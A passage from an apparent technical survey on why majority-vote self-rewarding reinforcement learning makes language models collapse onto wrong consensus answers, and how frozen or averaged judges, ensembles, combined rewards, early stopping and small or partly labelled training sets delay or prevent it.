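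In the earlier example of 100 independent questions, the more likely answer is right on 80. By an unpublished calculation, labels from a single vote of three samples are right only 59% of the time, and labels from a vote of 64 samples 77% of the time. Fixed labels keep any sampling error from the original vote. A frozen model that votes again each time a question comes up avoids this, because the errors average out and the policy moves towards the frozen model's more likely answer. Accuracy then reaches 80%, the same as with sharpening alone.

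A frozen judge also stops a shared preference from growing. In the earlier example where chance shifts every answer slightly towards yes, the policy's own votes make the shift grow. If each question's label is instead fixed at the answer the policy originally favoured, the average update is about −0.005, so the shift fades. Always answering yes is no longer a stable fixed point, because the questions labelled no keep pushing the policy back.

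This protection covers only the questions that have labels. When He and colleagues fixed pseudo-labels in advance for 1,024 questions, accuracy on separate competition problems still fell to zero.

A frozen judge also limits what the model can learn. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems, using fixed majority labels, a form of frozen judge, as a baseline. Average accuracy over six tests was 38.0% before training, 43.1% with the fixed labels, 42.2% with majority voting by the current policy and 51.4% with correct answers. The fixed labels gave less than two-fifths of the gain from correct answers. Replacing the frozen judge with the improved policy could raise this limit, but doing so repeatedly brings back the feedback loop, as resetting the reference does for a KL penalty.

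### A judge that follows slowly

A compromise is to let the judge follow the policy at a distance. After each step, the program sets the judge's parameters to a weighted average of their old values and the policy's current ones:

$$\theta_{\text{judge}}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{judge}}+(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}.$$

If the policy stops moving, a judge with m = 0.99 covers half the distance to it in 69 steps and 99% in about 460. The judge can therefore resist a brief fluctuation in the policy but not a lasting drift.

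The two-answer model shows what this does to the end state. Suppose the policy earns a reward for matching one answer sampled from the judge, and the judge's logit closes the gap to the policy's at rate κ. Training can stop only when the two agree, so the fixed points are the same as for a single model. Near indecision, a preference for one answer grows at the rate

$$s=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\kappa^2+\kappa/2}-\kappa\right).$$

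These figures come from another unpublished calculation. If the judge follows the model instantly, the rate is s = 1/8, the same as for a model that judges itself. With κ = 0.01, the rate is 0.031, about a quarter of that. The rate is positive for any κ above zero, so averaging slows the drift but does not reverse it.

A slow judge can also shrink the basin of collapse when questions share a direction. If the judge hardly changes while the policy becomes confident on each question, it acts as a frozen judge during the period when a shared preference would otherwise grow. This works only if the judge changes slowly compared with the growth of the shared preference, and nobody has measured how fast that preference grows in a large language model.

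*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an averaged judge on Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on MATH problems. For each problem, the policy generates 24 responses and the averaged model generates 8. A filter removes responses with unusually low entropy for that problem, and the majority answer among the rest becomes the pseudo-label. Only the policy's responses receive rewards.

Because the averaged model casts only a quarter of the votes, the policy can outvote it. Once the policy gives an answer more than two-thirds of the time, that answer will usually win even if all eight of the averaged model's votes go to another answer. The averaged model can therefore change the result only when the vote is close, which isn't enough to reverse a collapse that has already happened.

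With majority voting alone, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, peaked at 79.2% and ended at 47.5%. The M-GRPO run ended at 79.75%. Most of the benefit came from the averaged judge, since accuracy without the filter was still 79.7%. The results table labels this row as a second baseline, but the gains quoted in the text show that it is M-GRPO. The method clearly prevented the collapse for the length of this run, but it may only have slowed the drift. The experiments did not include a comparison with training on correct answers.

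Bai and colleagues also drew more responses from the policy without an averaged judge. Going from 16 to 64 responses per problem raised peak accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to 79.2%, but 128 responses gave only 76.2%. More responses slowed the later decline but didn't prevent it. The effect on timing was reversed in DAPO runs by He and colleagues, where collapse came slightly later with 16 responses than with 32. In Ding's simulations, larger groups raised the critical number of questions. The number of responses can therefore affect when collapse occurs and sometimes which models are at risk, but it does not remove the collapsed state.

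In *Co-rewarding*'s second version, Co-rewarding-II, only the averaged model votes, so the current policy cannot directly change the result. The averaging weight follows a schedule that makes this judge change quickly at first and then more and more slowly. According to the formula, the weight on the judge's old parameters reaches exactly 1 at the last planned step, so by then the judge has stopped changing. Some of the stability may therefore come from the judge being nearly frozen late in the run. A schedule twice as long would let the judge follow the policy for longer, so a stable short run doesn't show that a longer one would be stable.

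### Two models that reward each other

Two models can also supply each other's pseudo-labels. Suppose each earns a reward for matching one answer sampled from the other, and let p₁ and p₂ be their probabilities of the correct answer. The following calculation is unpublished too. The logits change at the rates

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt}=p_1(1-p_1)(2p_2-1),\qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt}=p_2(1-p_2)(2p_1-1).$$

If one model gives yes a probability of 1 and the other gives no a probability of 1, any small deviation in either model grows, so the disagreement is unstable. If both give the same answer a probability of 1, small deviations disappear. The two stable end states are therefore agreement on the right answer and agreement on the wrong one.

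When p is near 1/2 for both models, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and 2p − 1 is about z/2, so the equations become dz₁/dt = z₂/8 and dz₂/dt = z₁/8. The difference between the logits then shrinks at rate 1/8 and their sum grows at rate 1/8, so a preference that both models share grows as fast as it would in one model training alone.

When the two models disagree, both end up with the more confident model's answer. Suppose the first gives the correct answer with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2. Their logits are 0.85 and −1.39, and the sum is negative, so both end up wrong. The second model's probability of the wrong answer initially dips from 0.80 to 0.76, while the first model's probability of the correct answer falls to 1/2. Once it drops below 1/2, each model raises the other's probability of the wrong answer.

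A second model helps a little against a preference that spreads between questions. If the two models start with independent accidental preferences, these partly cancel, and their average is typically smaller by a factor of √2. In Ding's formula, the critical number of questions depends on the logarithm of the initial noise, so it rises by only about 13%, from 506 to roughly 570 in the earlier example.

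The same equations describe Co-rewarding-I, which pairs each question with a rephrased version and uses the majority answer to one as the pseudo-label for the other. Here p₁ and p₂ are one model's probabilities of answering correctly under the two wordings. Rephrasing helps when a mistake depends on the wording, but not when the model makes the same mathematical mistake under both. A model that answers 0 to everything still gets full reward on both versions.

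Co-rewarding-III combines rephrasing with the averaged judge. After training on MATH, the three versions gave the following accuracies for Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rephrased questions (I) | 81.2% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Averaged judge (II) | 80.8% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both (III) | 81.4% | 54.1% | 13.3% |
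| Correct answers | 82.6% | 54.2% | 17.2% |

The new judges came closer than majority voting to the results of training on correct answers on the first two tests, but did worse than majority voting on AIME, the hardest. Majority voting had kept most of its gains in these results, so the table measures the quality of the pseudo-labels more than resistance to collapse. However, *Co-rewarding* also reports stable training curves in settings where the baselines collapsed.

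He and colleagues classify voting across rephrased questions and voting across several models as intrinsic rewards, which come only from the models themselves. They argue that all such rewards sharpen existing preferences. The two-model calculation supports this for the end states, although the preference being sharpened is the pair's rather than either model's alone.

### When judges make the same mistakes

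Several judges are useful when their errors differ. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=78.4\%.$$

If the three judges always fail on the same questions, their vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single judge. If their errors coincide on half the questions and are independent on the rest, the vote is right about 74% of the time, and adding more judges could raise that to at most 85%.

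Separately trained language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. Larger, more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. This makes it harder to find independent judges among the best models.

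Earlier work on reward models found the same limit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained language models against several small reward models and judged quality with a larger one. They used the lowest score in the group or subtracted a penalty when the reward models disagreed. Combined with a small KL penalty, this largely prevented the decline in quality caused by training against a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced such failures without eliminating them, because the trained model could still exploit errors that all the reward models shared. Ensembles worked better when their reward models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

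Those reward models stayed fixed while the language model trained. When the judges also learn from one another, training can make their errors more similar.

### Two copies with a pooled vote

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, built an ensemble from copies of one starting model. Their method, RLER, usually trains two copies and works as follows:

1. Each copy samples eight responses to a question, and the program pools the answers.
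2. A response gets a hard reward of 1 if it matches the pooled majority and 0 otherwise, and a soft reward equal to its answer's share of the pool.
3. The final reward mixes the two, with more weight on the hard reward when the ensemble is more confident.
4. The program drops some of the responses, keeping fewer from a weak majority.
5. Each copy trains on its own share of the questions, and at the end the program merges the copies into one model.

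Suppose ten of the 16 responses give the answer 9 and six give 8. If the ensemble's confidence equals the vote share, 0.625, a response ending in 9 earns 0.375 × 0.625 + 0.625 × 1 ≈ 0.86 and one ending in 8 earns 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 0.14. The selection rule then keeps five responses of each kind. (The actual calculation also adjusts confidence using token probabilities.)

The soft reward gives minority answers some credit, but the majority answer always earns more. If all the responses agree, each earns 1 and the reward produces no update. The copies can therefore still end in a wrong consensus under RLER, although RLER can change how often they do.

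Tan and colleagues compared the method with training on correct answers in several settings. The figures below are average accuracies. The DAPO and BigMath runs used two copies, and the arithmetic runs used four.

| Model and training data | Before training | Majority vote | RLER | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 25.7% | 33.0% | 37.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BigMath | 13.5% | 14.1% | 16.2% | 17.3% |
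| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, arithmetic | 30.7% | 48.4% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic | 41.5% | 57.4% | 71.5% | 93.2% |

The researchers generated the 375,000 arithmetic problems themselves, so the models could not have seen them during pretraining. The small Qwen model gained 30 percentage points with RLER but would have gained 52 if trained with correct answers. Before training, it could solve 89.2% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts. After RLER, it could solve 75.8%, and after ordinary majority voting, 60.2%. Both methods raised the model's average accuracy, but it stopped finding the correct answer to some problems in 16 attempts, as would be expected if training sharpened it towards a wrong majority.

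The ensemble accounted for most of the improvement. On arithmetic with the small Qwen model, majority voting gave 57.4% within one model and 67.6% across the ensemble. Mixing hard and soft rewards raised this to 69.6%, and dropping responses raised it to 71.5%. A soft reward, which rewards each answer in proportion to its vote share, did not help on its own. It gave 56.9% with a single model, and on DAPO it gave 27.1%, well below the 33.0% from a hard vote.

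Using more than two copies brought little further benefit. With 16 responses per question on DAPO, accuracy was 37.5% with two copies, 37.6% with four and 37.2% with eight. More copies disagree more, but each contributes fewer responses, and all share the starting model's mistakes.

Tan and colleagues also measured how the ensemble's benefit changed during the DAPO run. The next table gives the pooled vote's accuracy minus the average accuracy of the two copies, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the copies' answer distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

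| Progress through training | Gain from pooling (percentage points) | Divergence between the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| 20% | 3.7 | 0.071 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 0.079 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.071 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 0.069 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 0.068 |

The copies start out identical but quickly diverge because they train on different questions. The gain from pooling their answers peaks at 40% of the run and has more than halved by the end, while the divergence hardly changes after 60%. The copies still give different answers, but pooling them corrects fewer mistakes. The last value of the gain could be noise. If the decline is real, a longer run would lose most of the protection from pooling while the copies still looked diverse.

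The run was stable. In the 11 checkpoints around the best one, the variance of accuracy was 2.1 with RLER and 32 with majority voting. Accuracy also improved smoothly as the training data grew from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples. This is better evidence than one short run, but it doesn't show what would happen if training started from two copies that already agreed on wrong answers.

Replacing the vote with the model's own grades gave worse results. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B graded its own responses on DAPO, average accuracy fell from 25.7% to 13.4%. A judge needs to make different errors from the policy, and prompting the same model to grade its responses does not guarantee that.

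### Two rewards from one model

Another option is to keep one model and score its responses in two ways. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines a soft vote, which is the share of responses that give the same answer, with self-certainty, the confidence reward described earlier. Rewarding agreement alone doesn't constrain the text before the answer, while rewarding certainty alone encourages short, repetitive text. Each reward is meant to penalise the failure that the other allows.

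The program converts each reward to an advantage separately, dividing by that reward's standard deviation within the group, and then averages the two advantages. Normalizing first matters because the rewards have different scales. When Joarder and colleagues added the raw rewards first, self-certainty dominated the update by roughly a factor of ten and the vote had almost no effect.

They also added a treatment called KL-Cov. In each batch, it selects the 2% of tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. A token scores highly if its log-probability and advantage are both above average or both below average. KL-Cov then penalises changes in the selected tokens' probabilities relative to the policy that produced the batch.

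The first comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on MATH with seven responses per question. Accuracy is on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Agreement only | 75.0% at step 60, then a fall from 71.8% to 0% between steps 120 and 140 |
| Self-certainty only | Responses shrink from about 990 to 100 tokens by step 60; accuracy later falls to 0% |
| Both | 65% to 73% until step 200, then a fall from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260 |
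| Both, with KL-Cov | No collapse by step 340; 89% of peak accuracy remains |
| Correct answers | No collapse by step 340; 98% of peak accuracy remains |

Combining the rewards postponed collapse by about 120 steps compared with agreement alone, but did not prevent it. A second reward removes a bad end state only if that state scores poorly on it. The two-reward run ended in short, template-like responses, which can score highly on both measures because a model that writes the same short text and the same answer every time is both unanimous and certain.

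KL-Cov's contribution is harder to judge. The run lasted 340 steps, about 2.5 times as long as the agreement-only model took to collapse but only about 1.4 times as long as the two-reward model took. Accuracy had also fallen further from its peak than in training with correct answers, which might be noise or the start of a slow decline.

Three runs with penalty weights from 0.0005 to 0.1 all stayed healthy to step 280, which the paper interprets as robustness. The result is also surprising, because the penalty has no effect on the first update after sampling, and at the lowest weight it should have little effect on later ones. The treatment also removes the usual limit on update size for the selected tokens, so the benefit may come from that change. Each setting was run only once, so chance could explain part of the difference between the treated and untreated runs.

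Results with other models were similar. Qwen2.5-3B kept 95% of its peak accuracy on GSM8K after 340 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B kept all of it after 240, whereas self-certainty alone destroyed the same 7B model in half as many steps. At step 160, the 1.5B model scored 68.3%, against 74.9% when trained with correct answers, and the 3B model scored 80.7%, against 84.9%. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the self-certainty run had declined but not collapsed by step 200, so that comparison provides little evidence about prevention. Joarder and colleagues claim only that the method resists collapse.

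### Weighting every answer and penalising weak agreement

RESTRAIN, the method of Yu and colleagues, changes how the program uses the votes and includes a small frozen component. For each question, it samples 16 responses and treats every distinct answer as a possible pseudo-label. It calculates an update for each answer and combines them, giving more weight to more common answers. If no answer appears at least three times, it sets all the rewards to zero and lowers the probability of every response. The frozen component is a fixed weight that scales each question's update by how consistently the starting model answered that question.

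Another unpublished calculation covers the simple case in which only two answers are possible. RESTRAIN's updates for the two pseudo-labels then point in exactly opposite directions. If 12 responses are yes and 4 are no, and the weights are proportional to the votes, the combined update is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 times the ordinary one and still favours yes. If a model always gives the same answer, the unanimous vote produces no update and the penalty for weak agreement never applies, so RESTRAIN does not move the model out of the collapsed state.

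The experiment is nevertheless the longest comparison among these methods. On DAPO, majority voting with Qwen3-4B-Base began to collapse after about 50 steps. Yu and colleagues report that RESTRAIN remained stable throughout the 1,600 steps plotted, about 32 times as long. If RESTRAIN only delayed collapse, the delay would have to be very large, so the method may instead have moved the starting model out of the basin of collapse.

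RESTRAIN kept the same model stable for far longer than majority voting did, so engineering choices can greatly affect when collapse happens. This counts against He and colleagues' conclusion that the timing depends on what the model knew before training and not on engineering. The experiment is still compatible with their broader claim that these methods cannot escape the wrong consensus once it forms.

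RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% across six tests, against 51.4% for training on correct answers. The averages are close because RESTRAIN did better on the two science tests. On the four mathematics tests, it averaged 46.1%, against 49.0% for training on correct answers. With OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a model derived from Llama, the six-test averages were 35.8% for RESTRAIN and 39.6% for training on correct answers.

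Removing one part at a time shows what the stability depends on. When the program went back to a single majority label but kept the other two parts, training collapsed and average accuracy was 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Giving every answer equal weight made training collapse even sooner. Without the penalty for weak agreement, average accuracy was 42.1%. Ignoring the questions with weak agreement gave a similar result, so pushing the model away from its responses to those questions seems to matter. The penalty also needs careful tuning, since doubling its strength or applying it to questions with moderate agreement sharply reduced accuracy.

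Removing the frozen question weights had the least effect. The overall average fell to 47.7%, mostly because of lower scores on one science test, and the mathematics scores were almost unchanged. RESTRAIN's stability therefore comes mainly from how it treats uncertain votes while the model still produces several different answers. Training the collapsed majority-vote model with RESTRAIN would show whether the method has any effect once the model no longer produces those alternatives.

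## Stopping early and training on few questions

You can also leave the reward unchanged and limit the training, either by stopping before accuracy falls or by using only a few questions. Both have kept models from collapsing in experiments. A model stopped early would still collapse if training continued, whereas training on few questions seems to lead to a different final state.

### What an early stop can save

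With early stopping, the user keeps a copy of the model from before it collapses, so the result depends on choosing the stopping point well. Stopping early doesn't change the fixed points or their basins, so further training would still lead to collapse.

In the earlier example of 100 independent questions, accuracy rises steadily from 56% to 80%, so stopping early lowers the final accuracy. Stopping early helps only when training on some questions makes the answers to others worse.

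Early stopping does not help on the 20 questions whose initial majority answer is wrong. By the time the favoured answers reach a probability of 0.9, average accuracy has risen to 74%, but accuracy on these questions has fallen from 40% to 10%. Their accuracy is highest before training starts, so stopping when average accuracy peaks is too late for them.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in real models in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained three models with majority voting on questions from mathematics tests and tracked each question separately. Overall, the models could already solve 44.5% of the questions before training. They learned to solve only another 0.7%, and their accuracy fell on 21.6%. Weak models deteriorated most. On MATH500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of the questions for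 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Once accuracy on a question had fallen, it rarely recovered.

These losses were not visible in the average accuracy. The Llama model's average on MATH500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though its accuracy fell on more than half the questions. If its accuracy on all of those questions had fallen to zero, the average could not have exceeded 46.2%. Therefore, either the model still answered many of them correctly some of the time, or the average and the share of questions with falling accuracy come from different points in the run.

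When answers to a question compete, the eventual winner also tends to take the lead for good well before the model becomes confident in it. In a simulated example by Hwang and colleagues, the leading answer had changed for the last time in 90% of runs long before the typical run reached 95% confidence in one answer. The model may already have settled on many wrong answers by the time average accuracy peaks.

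### Choosing when to stop

The most reliable signal for when to stop is accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped at the step where accuracy on them was highest. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so it was close to its best at that point.

A set of this size is large enough if the model answers each question several times. At 30% accuracy, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points with one response per question, and below 1 point with 32. But the set can only reveal a decline on the kinds of questions it contains, and the average accuracy can hide declines on individual questions, as in the Llama example.

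Signals that need no correct answers are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. In the DAPO run, KL divergence jumped just as accuracy began to fall, so the jump gave no advance warning, though a user could still treat it as a sign to return to an earlier checkpoint. No single level of divergence works as a stopping point for every run, because useful learning also increases it. On the easiest third of DAPO, divergence was slightly higher than in training with correct answers, but accuracy did not fall.

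A high majority-vote reward is an even weaker sign of collapse. On the same easy questions, the reward quickly approached 1 and settled at around 0.9, while accuracy didn't collapse. Stopping when the reward levelled off near its maximum would have ended a healthy run. A sudden rise in the reward isn't conclusive either, because training on very few questions produces rapid consensus without a collapse.

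Token entropy can move in either direction. It rose sharply when Shafayat and colleagues' model began to write random text, but in He and colleagues' experiments, majority voting lowered it faster than training on correct answers did.

Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. In their runs, the flip rate rose early, while correct answers were still competing for the majority, and then fell before average accuracy visibly dropped. It is the only one of these label-free signals with some evidence of advance warning.

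However, a falling flip rate shows that the model is settling on an answer, not that the answer is right. In the two-answer model with three samples, the majority answer changes half the time when both answers are equally likely. It changes about 5% of the time whether the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1.

Measuring the flip rate also requires repeated votes on the same questions. During the first pass through a large set such as DAPO, each question comes up only once, so it has no earlier vote to compare against. The program would need to keep a separate set of unlabelled questions and vote on them regularly.

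### Stopping one question at a time

Instead of ending the whole run, a program can stop training on individual questions. Lin and colleagues do this in a method called TTRL-Guard, which has three parts:

- It reduces the reward for a question while its majority answer keeps changing.
- It gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the flip rate is high.
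- It skips some updates on questions that were once contested but now have a strong majority. It skips at most a quarter of the questions in any step.

With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method reduced the share of questions that got worse to 28.0%, from 60.2%. Average accuracy over four tests was 24.1% with ordinary majority voting, 26.8% with skipping alone and 29.2% with all three parts of the method. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose average rose from 57.6% to 59.7%.

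Skipping a question cannot correct a wrong answer that training has already settled on. It can only prevent further damage, including to other questions. Skipping could also have a drawback that the experiments did not examine. In Ding's model, questions with very confident answers counteract a shared preference, and skipping them would remove part of that effect.

### How soon collapse comes

Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to predict when a run will collapse, and therefore to choose its length in advance. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted about 1,000 steps with their most stable settings but collapsed within 20 steps when they reduced the mini-batch size to 1.

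The mini-batch size is the number of questions used for each parameter update. At each step, the program samples responses to 64 questions. It makes one update before sampling again if the mini-batch size is 64, but 64 updates from the same responses if the size is 1, so the later updates use rewards from an earlier version of the policy. He et al. attribute the faster collapse to these outdated rewards.

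Much of the difference may come from counting steps rather than updates. Twenty steps with 64 updates each make 1,280 updates, which is close to the roughly 1,000 in the most stable run. If each update moves the parameters by a similar amount, as is roughly true with the Adam optimiser, the two models' parameters had moved similar distances. Outdated rewards may still matter, but testing this would require comparing runs at equal numbers of updates.

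Larger models collapsed sooner in both size comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and the 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker collapsed about 40 steps later than the 8-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues suggest that a larger model responds more strongly to errors in the pseudo-labels. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a stopping time found with a small model may be too late for a larger one.

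Earlier training also affects how long a model lasts, even when it isn't training on worked solutions. In both the Llama and Qwen families, versions trained on mathematics outlasted the base models. The instruction-trained version lasted longest among the Llama models, but the instruction-trained Qwen model saturated by step 180, as its base model did.

### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. measure this variation with the Model Collapse Step, the collapse step described earlier, at which agreement between the majority-vote reward and the true reward falls below 1%. They propose it as a quick way to choose a model for training on correct answers, because models that collapsed later also gained more from such training.

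The order of the seven models stayed roughly the same across different settings. However, with a mini-batch size of 1 and eight responses per question, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195 steps. The relationship may therefore reflect a difference between these two groups more than a steady trend across all seven models.

The measure needs reference answers, although the paper says it doesn't. Its formula compares each majority-vote reward with a true reward, which is 1 only if the response matches the reference answer. The training updates don't use those answers, but finding the collapse step does. A small labelled set might be enough to estimate that step, and a label-free substitute for the measure would need its own test.

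The claimed saving in computation also depends on the number of questions per step. The paper estimates that measuring collapse takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than a full training run on correct answers for each model, assuming 32 questions per step. With 64, the default elsewhere in the paper, it would take about 2.8 times fewer.

The 1% threshold suits questions with many possible answers. Suppose a completely collapsed model answers A to every multiple-choice question, and A is correct a quarter of the time. The two rewards then agree on 25% of responses, so the model never reaches the threshold.

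The 1% agreement threshold comes much too late for early stopping, because accuracy peaks well before agreement falls that far. A collapse step measured with settings that speed up collapse also doesn't show when accuracy peaks under ordinary settings. That step can help a user choose a model, but the user still needs another signal to choose a checkpoint.

### Varying the number of questions

He and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about small training sets. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO of different sizes, each time for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. These settings determine the number of passes over each subset, shown in the next table.

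| Questions in the set | Passes through the set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Collapse |

The runs in the table all had the same number of steps, so the length of training can't explain the result. In another comparison, the researchers trained for one pass on each of four datasets with between 8,000 and 56,000 questions. The runs on the two largest datasets showed clear signs of collapse, but they also lasted several times as long as the run on the smallest, so longer training alone could explain the collapse.

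The number of questions is not the only factor, however. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten passes on 919 past AIME questions, or about 575 steps, and it did about as well as when trained on correct answers. Their stable runs on the easiest third of DAPO used about 5,800 questions. They could select these questions without knowing the answers, by choosing those on which the model's answers already agreed most often. This fits Ding's account, in which high initial confidence raises the critical number of questions.

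He et al. attribute the stability of training on small question sets to local overfitting, in which the model becomes certain about particular questions without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 questions and about twice that with 512.

The reported divergence of 0.057 nats is probably an average per token, although the paper's formula measures divergence over a whole response. The majority-vote reward in the 32-question run approached 1, so nearly all the responses to each question ended in the same answer. For the whole-response divergence to be only 0.057 nats, the original model would have had to give those answers about 94% of the time. On four easier problems in the same paper, the most common answer initially made up between 7% and 15% of responses.

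The comparison still shows that the model moved further with 512 questions. It doesn't show whether the change was local, because He and colleagues measured the divergence only on the training questions. Measuring it on other questions would test their explanation directly.

### Training on wrong majorities

He and colleagues also tested whether a small training set is still safe when its pseudo-labels are wrong. They sampled 64 responses to each DAPO question and selected 32 questions on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained on these questions, using the usual vote among eight responses to set the pseudo-labels.

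In a few early steps, one or two of the votes favoured the correct answer by chance. After about 100 steps, none did, and the majority-vote reward was approaching its maximum. The model had settled on wrong answers to the training questions, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

On the 32 training questions, this was self-reward collapse, but the damage did not spread to other questions. The two-answer model with a shared direction predicts the same, because the growth of a shared preference depends on the number of questions and the model's confidence, not on whether its answers are right. A small set of wrong majorities should therefore be no more likely to affect other questions than a small set of right ones.

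The experiment does not establish why accuracy improved elsewhere. The model may have learned useful reasoning steps from questions with wrong final answers. It may also have learned something simpler, such as ending its responses with a readable answer, since a response without one cannot match the majority. Training on the same questions with arbitrary pseudo-labels would help separate these explanations.

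### A different end state

These results suggest that training on a small set of questions leads to a different end state from training on a large one, as Ding's model predicts. With a small set, the trained model's mistakes stay on individual questions instead of spreading.

The strongest evidence is that the models in the small-set runs seem to have stopped changing because they ran out of training signal, whereas a model drifting slowly towards collapse would still be changing. The 32-question run visited each question 600 times, compared with about 38 times for the 512-question run. Its votes had become almost unanimous, which left little to drive further change. Shafayat and colleagues give the same explanation for the stability of their run on 30 AIME questions.

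However, the signal does not disappear. With 32 questions per step and eight responses per question, if each response gives the favoured answer with probability 0.999, about 23% of steps still contain at least one different answer. Each of these steps produces an update, which GRPO enlarges by dividing by the small standard deviation of the rewards. The updates favour the existing majority, but they also change parameters that affect other questions, and these changes could accumulate over thousands of steps.

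The published runs are too short to rule this out. He et al. trained for 600 steps, and Hwang et al. tracked training on sets of up to 64 questions for 300 steps. Ding's simulations below the critical size ran for ten times the usual length without collapsing, but they used a simplified model. A run of 10,000 steps on 32 questions, with regular tests on other questions, would provide much stronger evidence about language models.

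Even if a model trained on few questions never collapses, a model that has already collapsed earns the full reward on 32 questions, just as it does on 17,000. A small training set therefore narrows the range of starting points that lead to collapse, but the collapsed state still exists.

### Test-time training

Small training sets suit test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. He et al. compared training on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 with training on DAPO, using 40 questions per step in both cases. When the model trained on AMC, the majority-vote reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. When it trained on DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell as usual.

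A user who only wants better answers to a fixed set of questions can take a majority vote from the original model without any training, so the benefit of test-time training should be measured against that vote. Shafayat and colleagues found a noticeable but limited improvement when they also took a majority vote from the trained model. The improvement was greater on larger test sets, which also carry a greater risk of collapse.

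He and colleagues report a larger effect after 100 passes over 30 AIME questions. After training, single responses from two Qwen2.5-Math models were more accurate than a majority vote of 1,024 responses from the original models, by 12 percentage points for the smaller model and 17 for the larger. If training had only made the models settle on their initial majority answers, accuracy could not have exceeded that vote. Some wrong majority answers must therefore have become right, presumably because training on the other questions helped. The run lasted only 100 steps, so it is better evidence of early gains than of long-term stability.

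Test-time training also makes the model's confidence less useful. Before training, a vote of five out of eight indicates some doubt. Afterwards, nearly every vote is unanimous, whether the answer is right or wrong. Keeping the original vote counts lets a user still identify doubtful answers.

A shared preference can carry over from one set of questions to the next if the program keeps training the same model, but not if it returns to the original model each time. An unpublished calculation with Ding's formula illustrates the risk. It uses sets of 32 questions with the same values as before, λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5. If training on each set stops when the favoured answers reach a probability of 0.79, an existing shared shift grows by a factor of 1.18 per set. After 16 sets it has grown about 14-fold, the same as with one set of 512 questions.

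Training for longer on each set reverses this effect in the model. Once the favoured answers pass 0.79, further training starts to reduce the shared shift. If training continues until they reach 0.99, each set multiplies the original shift by about 0.57, although sampling adds new noise each time. Stopping early on every set could therefore make a long sequence of small sets less safe, because training ends just as it would begin to reduce the shift. No published experiment has tested this in a language model, so for now returning to the original model after each set is the safer choice.

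## Mixing in a small set of labelled questions

A user can put correct answers into the reward itself by training on a few questions with known answers alongside many without. The fixes so far used correct answers, if at all, only to help the user choose when to stop training. A known answer changes the outcome of training for its own question. Whether it also protects the unlabelled questions depends on the parameters they share with the labelled ones.

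### A label on the question itself

Suppose a share α of the reward on a question comes from the known answer and the rest from the majority vote. The unpublished calculation below adds this share to the two-answer model with three samples.

If two of the three samples are correct, the label and the vote agree, and the update has its full size. If two are wrong, the label works against the vote, and the update towards the wrong answer shrinks to 1 − 2α of its usual size. Together these give

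$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)\big[(1-\alpha)(2p-1)+\alpha\big].$$

The unstable fixed point, where training tips from one answer to the other, moves from p = 1/2 to

$$p=\frac{1-2\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

The next table applies this to the earlier example of 100 independent questions, where the correct answer starts at 0.60 on 80 questions and at 0.40 on 20.

| Label share α | Tipping point | Final accuracy on the 100 questions |
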